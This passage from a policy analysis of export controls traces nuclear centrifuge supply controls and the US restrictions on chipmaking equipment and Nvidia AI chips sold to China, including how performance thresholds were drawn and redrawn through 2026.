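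Tahir claimed that the seizure missed another consignment for Libya on the same ship, and that he got electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks later. The police's decision to clear the Malaysian company calls for some caution, because the prime minister's son had a stake in the business. But the police fairly pointed out that most of the network's middlemen came from European countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The network exploited weak enforcement inside the group as well as the lack of controls outside it.

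In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls and to make private trafficking in nuclear weapons a crime. On paper, this closed the gap in Malaysian law. But the parts were still hard to recognise, so governments would still depend on intelligence about who was buying them.

### Can countries build centrifuges alone?

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who co-wrote the *Physics Today* article, went further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argued that nearly every country could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He relied on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few engineers and modest equipment.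 In a sympathetic reply, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts 13 of 20 that succeeded without outside help.

Kemp's explanation is that the technology a weapon requires has stayed the same while countries' industries have improved. In a 2014 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A fixed limit on centrifuges holds back a country seeking weapons material less each year, because the country needs only centrifuges that work, not the best ones, whereas a fixed limit on computer chips becomes more restrictive over time.

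The count of successes may make the task look easier than it is. Jenkins describes the twenty countries as those that built enrichment facilities, so the count does not show how often countries try and fail. It also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose engineers had advantages that Libya's lacked.

The countries that caused the most alarm also chose to buy. Iraq's programme struggled until several German engineers helped it build and test a modified Urenco design. Libya paid for parts and designs but never got a working programme. Iran had Khan's help from 1987 but did not test its first complete cascade, a linked set of 164 machines, until 2006. Iran suspended the work for part of those nineteen years under diplomatic pressure, and poor management may explain some of the remaining delay. Even so, Iran would have needed much less time if it could have bought a finished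 plant openly.

Buying parts abroad also makes a secret programme easier to discover. Libya's programme came to light through a shipment, and a country that made every part itself would have had no shipment to search. Better controls could therefore make secret programmes harder to find, since they push determined governments towards building everything at home, where intelligence agencies have less to detect. Kemp himself warns that secret centrifuge plants are hard to detect, which makes this trade-off more serious.

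Kemp accepted that the controls make the task slower and harder, restrict access to high-performance centrifuges and help against other routes to a weapon. He did not propose abolishing them. He also thought that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed largely because they could not run a research programme, and that technical barriers made this weakness worse. He disagreed with defenders of the controls mostly about how long a delay lasts and how much governments should rely on it.

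Supplier countries may also shorten the delay themselves by developing new enrichment methods at home. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* criticises the US government for not assessing whether one such method, laser enrichment, would help other countries build plants that are harder to find. The nuclear regulator argued that such an assessment was outside its role.

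### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Supply controls cannot explain why most of the other capable countries have not done so. Kemp lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently, and most of them did not go on to build weapons. He thinks they valued their trade and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon they did not urgently need. A widespread belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons also helped deter them.

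Jenkins gives more credit to the treaty in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. In his view, its members benefit from one another's restraint, do not want an arms race with their neighbours, and know that others might attack them before they finished a weapon. Inspection supports this restraint, because a government that can see its neighbour has no weapons programme has less reason to start one. Some of the lack of demand therefore results from inspection, so the two causes cannot be fully separated.

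Supply controls matter mainly for the few governments that want weapons and cannot easily make them. Suppose fifty countries could afford a weapons programme, but forty-five do not want one. If controls stop two of the other five, forty-seven countries have no weapons, forty-five of them because they do not want any. The controls account for only two of the forty-seven, but those two may be the countries whose neighbours have most to fear.

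Delay also gives governments time to change their minds. Libya asked Khan for centrifuges in 1997 and gave them up after the seizure of 2003. If Libya could have bought a complete plant in 1997, Britain and the United States would have had much less time to persuade it. This is probably the best case for the supply controls, although the outcome also depended on intelligence and diplomacy.

Jenkins counts nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. By his account, all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon, either on their own or because others persuaded them. The record looks worse if it includes North Korea, which did secret work as a member, left in 2003 and built weapons. North Korea had few allies and little trade, so other countries could put little pressure on it through either. Kemp named North Korea and Iran among the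 hard cases for the same reason.

The treaty's members have also struggled to agree on its future. Their review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a joint statement, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2026, the American delegate blamed Iran and said the conferences might have lost their relevance, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The supplier lists do not depend on such agreement. The Zangger Committee, which includes the United States, Russia and China, last updated its list in November 2025.

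## Chipmaking equipment for China since 2019

A chipmaker has to keep improving, unlike a country that wants a basic centrifuge, and that requires new machines. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make the best ones. The hardest to replace are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2019 the United States began trying to keep the newest kind of lithography machine from China, and has since extended its controls to much of the other equipment in an advanced chip factory.

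### Why lithography is a choke point

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate and a set of lenses onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends on the light and the lens:

*smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

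The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k stands for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. This technique, called immersion, gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Most extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nanometres. (Names such as "7 nanometre" are labels for generations of chips and do not give the size of any feature.)

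The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A rival would need suppliers as well as a design. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the German optics firm Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML.

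A rival to ASML would also need customers. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in the field, rates the immersion machines of the Japanese firm Nikon as highly as ASML's in *Lithography War* (2026), but says Nikon cannot get them into advanced factories. If that is right, a Chinese firm could match ASML's engineering and still struggle to sell its machines, unless someone made Chinese factories buy them.

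### From a cancelled licence to a country-wide rule

American policy had long been to sell China older chipmaking equipment and reserve the most advanced for allies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, cites a 2002 government review that states this policy openly. In July 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Chinese chipmakers have had to work without EUV since.

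In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, stopping it from buying American items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Many chipmaking machines can be used for several generations of chips, so this wording did not cover equipment that worked for both 7-nanometre and 28-nanometre production.

Some early rules also covered only goods shipped from the United States. In 2020 Rick Wallace, the head of the American toolmaker KLA, told investors he expected a new rule to affect tools made in California, but KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

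The October 2022 rule went much further. It controlled exports of some equipment to all of China, added end-use controls, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there. Until then, American toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and fix problems. Industry sources told Allen that some toolmakers had done contract research on advanced processes. BIS was now restricting know-how along with machines, as the Bucy Report had urged in 1976. Support for older production lines stayed legal, at least until late 2024.

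### How SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on DUV machines. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines as close together as this chip requires, so a factory splits the pattern across several exposures.

If a design needs lines 40 nanometres apart, the factory can print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and etch them into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the lines in between. Another method deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line itself, leaving two lines in place of one. Taiwan's TSMC, the industry leader, made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV before it moved to EUV.

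The extra steps take time and cause errors. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, each lithography machine can process only a quarter as many wafers for that layer. Every exposure must also line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If a process adds 40 steps and each one ruins 0.5 percent of the remaining chips, only 82 percent survive them all.

SMIC also fits fewer transistors into the same space. Unconfirmed figures put its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for a recent TSMC process. On those figures, a chip that takes up 3 square centimetres at TSMC would need almost 6 at SMIC. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and a simple model of the share that work is:

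*yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)*

If both factories had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 55 percent of the TSMC chips would work but only 30 percent of the SMIC ones. A standard wafer has room for about 235 of TSMC's smaller chips or 119 of SMIC's larger ones. TSMC would therefore get about 129 working chips from a wafer and SMIC about 36, before counting any damage from the extra exposures. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders can only estimate them.

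A state-backed company can absorb such losses for a long time. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, who said in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the same equipment. The gap in the controls let SMIC make advanced chips, but the lack of EUV made each one more expensive and limited how many SMIC could produce. The limit on volume matters more for AI than for phones.

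### Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2023, by agreement with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls to stop their toolmakers from taking the orders that American firms lost. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment, while the Netherlands controlled a smaller number of products. Neither government named China as a target or copied the American practice of applying national rules to companies abroad. Both took months to put their rules into effect.

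In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured how trade changed. Using monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024, they compared sales of controlled products to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales to China of similar products that the United States had not controlled.

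| Exports to China after US controls | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Equipment from other suppliers | +66% |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |

The increase from other suppliers was worth about $11.5 billion compared with their average annual exports before the controls. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export subsidy of about 13 percent would have had the same effect, assuming a 1 percent change in price changes trade by 5 percent. A second statistical method gave a rise of only 23 percent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

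The paper attributes the rise to Chinese firms turning to unrestricted suppliers. But American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so Chinese firms were buying more equipment in total, not just replacing American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. The effect took about eight months to appear. For the October 2022 rule, that was mid-2023, when the Dutch and Japanese rules were pending. Much of the increase was probably stockpiling. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would soon buy less.

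The United States tightened its equipment rules again in October 2023. In December 2024 it added about 140 Chinese firms to the Entity List and began to control high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need. (Bonnet and colleagues list these last measures under November 2023, but that should make little difference to their estimates, because their data end before December 2024.)

### The MATCH Act

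Chinese factories could still buy some immersion machines and have ASML maintain them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would restrict both. It would also give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

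ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. Negotiators later softened the bill's maintenance provision. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new text would allow it with American permission, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

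The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington's approach. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. A week earlier, his foreign minister had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The dispute resembles the one over the Soviet gas pipeline, but Washington has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline's suppliers because ASML depends on American technology.

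As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to vote within days.

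Some people who want to keep China behind also oppose the bill. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML could no longer service them, a Chinese toolmaker would take over the work and learn from it. It could copy the parts. More importantly, it could collect the data the machines produce as they run, which ASML uses to improve its designs and the factories cannot see.

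The point about data is stronger than the point about parts, although it rests on one anonymous insider's account. A chipmaker with many machines could already sacrifice one to study its parts, and Chinese engineers have already taken apart older ASML equipment. But ASML's maintenance helps keep SMIC's 7-nanometre lines running. Ending it would reduce output soon, while any help to Chinese toolmakers would take years to show. A licence requirement would at least let officials cut off the factories that make advanced chips while ASML kept its access to the rest.

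### China's own lithography machines

Chinese lithography machines have tended to reach customers later than announced. In the summer of 2023 the state-run Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said it would start delivering a machine for 28-nanometre chips. Three years later, the first Chinese immersion machines had still not reached customers. ChinaTechNews.com, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in July 2026 that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun mass-producing them, and that SMIC and two other chipmakers would get the first units that year.

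*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target for "mass production" of Chinese DUV machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate China would need 70 years to replace the 350 immersion machines it already has. Production could grow quickly, but it may depend on foreign parts. SMIC is testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm, and the Financial Times reported in September that the machine's lenses came from Zeiss. If so, the supply of lenses limits how many of these machines China can build.

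A Chinese EUV machine is further off. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, describes reports of a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it with parts from older ASML machines. According to James, it had not made any chips by August 2026.

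In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine, one of the hardest parts to build. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces 15 watts and that 90 percent of its components are made in China. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. With everything else equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer. InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026) reports that the company expects mass production in three to five years. Even then, someone would still have to build the rest of the machine and persuade a factory that it works.

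### Did the controls speed up China's industry?

Against the claim that the controls sped up China's own industry, Allen cites a government roadmap from September 2015, more than two years before the first of the modern American chip controls. It called for Chinese firms to supply:

- half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes, and half of the 90-nanometre lithography machines, before 2020
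- 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes before 2025
- immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had only 3.2 percent of world sales by value and 9.6 percent of sales in China, and almost everything they sold was for older generations of chips. They grew fast both before and after the controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed firms began rising rapidly after 2015, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 rule had set off a boom, that growth should have sped up.

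Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The rules of 2022 and 2023 cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts, and Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines, which reduced demand for domestic ones. But his figures omit Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, because these companies do not publish such data. The gap is serious because Huawei now coordinates the country's work on DUV machines, so the figures may miss some of the boom he was looking for.

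Allen also points to industries where the United States did not impose export controls. One is equipment for making silicon solar cells, where China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers until they could provide more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory, and those suppliers now serve its competitors too. These cases show that China can build an industry without being provoked by controls, but they cannot show that controls would have made no difference. Solar equipment is also much simpler than chipmaking equipment.

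Shivakumar and colleagues make the opposing case with newer figures, which fit together with Allen's as follows:

| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls tightened | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% (15% by Bernstein Research's estimate) | Allen |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

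The Chinese share of etching and thin-film deposition equipment reached 40 percent. Shivakumar and colleagues attribute this to a change in what Chinese chipmakers were willing to buy. An unproven machine can ruin a factory's wafers, so chipmakers preferred foreign ones for years, despite subsidies and government pressure to buy Chinese. Once Washington could cut off foreign machines at any time, they bought some Chinese ones as insurance. Chinese toolmakers gained orders, as well as production experience that subsidies could not provide.

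Some of the best evidence for this comes from Allen's own paper. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on replacing American equipment because they feared American controls, although no significant ones applied to YMTC yet.

The jump in the table probably overstates the effect. The estimates come from different sources, which may not count the same things. The end of stockpiling would also raise the domestic share even if domestic sales did not grow. Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy $45 billion of foreign machines and $5 billion of domestic ones in a year of stockpiling, a domestic share of 10 percent. If they then cut foreign purchases to $20 billion and still buy $5 billion at home, the share doubles to 20 percent.

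Shivakumar and colleagues also say that the 35 percent share beat a government target of 30 percent. But in the roadmap that Allen quotes, that target applies only to equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes, and Shivakumar and colleagues concede that most of the gains were probably in older generations.

Allen argues that no change in American policy would make China give up its goal of self-sufficiency. He is probably right, but China already had that goal when its factories were still choosing foreign machines, and the controls made those factories more willing to help reach it. The controls very likely sped up China's production of equipment for older chips, where its toolmakers already had usable products to sell. Under the same pressure and with a great deal of money, China has so far produced a handful of DUV lithography machines and an EUV prototype. In advanced chips, which American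 officials care most about, the controls have probably delayed China more than they have helped it. But sales of equipment for older chips give Chinese toolmakers money and experience for harder projects.

### What the controls cost suppliers

Foreign toolmakers' sales in China kept growing for several years despite the controls. The three largest American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster there than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. Stockpiling probably explains much of this, so some of those sales may have replaced later ones. Toolmakers can also make up part of any lost Chinese sales in other countries. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company plans for the number of wafers the world needs, whichever country makes them.

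American factories lost more than American companies did. In 2016 the three firms' equipment sales to China were worth 1.1 times all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. By 2024 they were worth 3.1 times as much as those exports, so at least two thirds of the firms' sales there were of machines made in other countries. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that applied only within the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam built its biggest factory in Malaysia.

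The European trade study by Bonnet and colleagues counts exports by country, and Singapore was among the places whose equipment exports to China rose. Some of the business that appears to have gone to America's rivals therefore went to American companies with factories abroad.

Research on individual companies finds clearer losses. Crosignani and colleagues (2026), whose work the European study summarises, found that American suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that came under export controls. The suppliers' profits, market value and employment suffered, while the Chinese customers rearranged their supply chains. The European study also cites research in which targeted Chinese firms that relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less innovative. These findings cover many kinds of supplier, so the effect on toolmakers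 alone could be larger or smaller.

Toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales in China were still rising, but far more slowly than if Chinese customers had not been replacing American equipment. Some of those customers now require suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. Allen concludes that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. This supports stricter controls only if the Netherlands and Japan adopt them too.

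## AI chips: how the performance limits were drawn and redrawn

The October 2022 rule that restricted chipmaking equipment also restricted finished AI chips. Chinese factories could make few of these, so Chinese companies bought most of theirs from Nvidia, an American firm whose chips TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. To control the sales, BIS had to define an advanced AI chip by numerical performance limits. It has changed the definition repeatedly since, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fall just outside it.

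### The October 2022 test

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips, each of which does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. BIS therefore measured both a chip's processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second.

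These limits closely matched the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a lower data rate. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Data rate, GB per second (limit 600) | Licence needed for China |
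|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

Only chips that reached both limits needed a licence, so Nvidia could keep the processing power unchanged and cut the data rate. The H800 was legal to export even though its processing score was more than three times the BIS limit.

The lower data rate most slowed jobs in which chips spent much of their time exchanging data, and it did not slow jobs that fit on one chip. If a 100-day training run on H100s spends 80 days calculating and 20 days exchanging data, the exchange takes 2.25 times as long on H800s, or 45 days, and the run takes 125. Engineers can recover some of that time by having the chips calculate while they wait for data.

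### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test and replaced it with a second measure of the chip itself:

*total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length*

*performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

TPP is essentially the processing score from 2022. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The area includes only silicon that a factory has made with an advanced process. A data-centre chip now needed a licence for China if it had either:

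- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

BIS also created a milder category just below these limits. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller had to notify BIS before sending one of these to China, and BIS could then require a licence.

A limit on TPP alone would have had the same weakness as the MTOPS limits on supercomputers, because buyers could link many smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into quarters, each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit. But each quarter would have had a quarter of the area, so it would have had the same density as the H100 and still needed a licence. Nvidia would have had to cut the chip into ten pieces to get each below a TPP of 1,600, and the buyer would have had to connect all ten to replace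 one H100.

A chipmaker can still lower the density by switching off part of a large chip. Nvidia did this with the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Chip area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
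| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 limit and its density was below 3.2, so it fell outside the milder category as well. It used as much silicon as an H100 but had only 15 percent of the processing power, so a Chinese company would have needed almost seven H20s to match one H100 for training.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

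Neither formula measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, and the H20's was about a fifth higher than the H100's.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H100 reads in about 21 milliseconds and the H20 in 17.5. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. For a single user, the H20 could therefore write about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

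The comparison changes when a chip serves many users, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. In this simplified example, arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. With enough users, the H100 would generate 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20. But the chip must also repeatedly reread each user's conversation, and when conversations are long, this again favours the H20, whose memory is faster and larger.

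The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, states in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that the H20 outperforms the H100 at running models. This is true of only some workloads. The advantage mattered more from late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering and so generate many more tokens.

### Three tiers of countries

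The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, extended the controls from China to the whole world. It aimed to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep most of the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. It sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
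|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s' worth per country through 2027, with extra for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards a country's total. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models.

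BIS set national totals in TPP, which avoided the problem of buyers linking many weaker chips. But the rule also restricted friendly countries, including some NATO members, that had done nothing to help China. Industry and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Most of the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were meanwhile unsure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied. In November 2026, a new rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and put Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from the old second tier back under a licence requirement.

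### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its data rate or a combination of the two, which addressed the gap in the 2023 formulas. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

In July the US government said it would grant the licences after all, a change that officials linked to a deal over Chinese rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip. By October, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip.

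In August 2025 President Trump said he might allow a stronger chip, a version of Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Press reports described such a chip, the B30A, with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price.

IFP calculated how much this weakening would handicap a Chinese company that built a training cluster from B30As. To match a cluster of B300s, it would need twice as many chips and would spend twice as much on the network between them. Its servers would cost 1.1 times as much and its energy 0.8 times. Servers make up about 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the total would be:

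*(0.71 × 1.1) + (0.19 × 2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 1.24*

By this estimate, the Chinese company would pay 24 percent more for the same computing power. The figure is rough because the specifications and prices came from press reports, but it shows why halving a chip's performance does little if the seller also halves its price.

### Permission for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip from 2024, but he did not approve the B30A. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 3.3 times the 2023 limit.

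BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That covered the H200 and a competing chip from AMD, the MI325X, but not the largest Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. The rule came with several conditions:

- Exports to China could not exceed half the volume that the company had shipped to customers in the United States.
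- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The buyers had to meet security requirements.

The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the volume limit allowed between 787,000 and one million H200s. A million H200s would provide about four times the computing power of China's own AI chip output that year. The ratio would be about 1.6 under the higher estimate of Chinese production that IFP had used five months earlier.

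Nvidia could probably have met the second condition for chips it already had. It held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The condition would be harder to meet for new chips, because memory and factory capacity were scarce. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s use as much memory as 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200. American customers would therefore lose about 1.7 units of computing power for each unit that China gained.

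### Where the H200s went

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but few arrived. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000. The US government had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. It told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

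By November several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to earlier Reuters reports cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

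These numbers are hard to reconcile. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the reported 600,000 may be too high. Either way, the number of H200s on the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands, a small fraction of what Washington had been willing to allow.

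On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. The January rule was still in force, so Washington would still consider licence applications. For most of 2026, Beijing had limited H200s more tightly than Washington had.

### The case for the largest possible lead

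Washington has changed course so often partly because officials and companies disagree about what a limit should achieve. In 2022, Sullivan said the goal was the largest possible lead, and IFP defends a similar position. With more computing power, American companies can train stronger models, run more experiments and serve more users. It also lets more companies work at the frontier, where each needs many chips.

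IFP estimated how many chips each country would obtain in 2026 under different policies, counting them in units of one B300. It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million units and that three quarters of those not sold to China would go to the United States. China would make 167,000 of its own. If China could buy or smuggle nothing, the American advantage would be:

*(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 = 31*

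The other estimates depend on how many American chips reach China and on whether chipmakers can increase production to meet Chinese demand. If they cannot, each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

| Policy in 2026 | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No legal exports, but China smuggles in 4% of US output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
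| Nvidia sells China B30As equal to 26% of its planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia sells China B30As equal to 45% of its planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All US chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

China accounted for 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. IFP summarizes its findings as a fall from 31 times to less than 4 times if the B30A goes on sale. Supply was very tight in 2026, with the main makers of high-bandwidth memory sold out for the year, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic.

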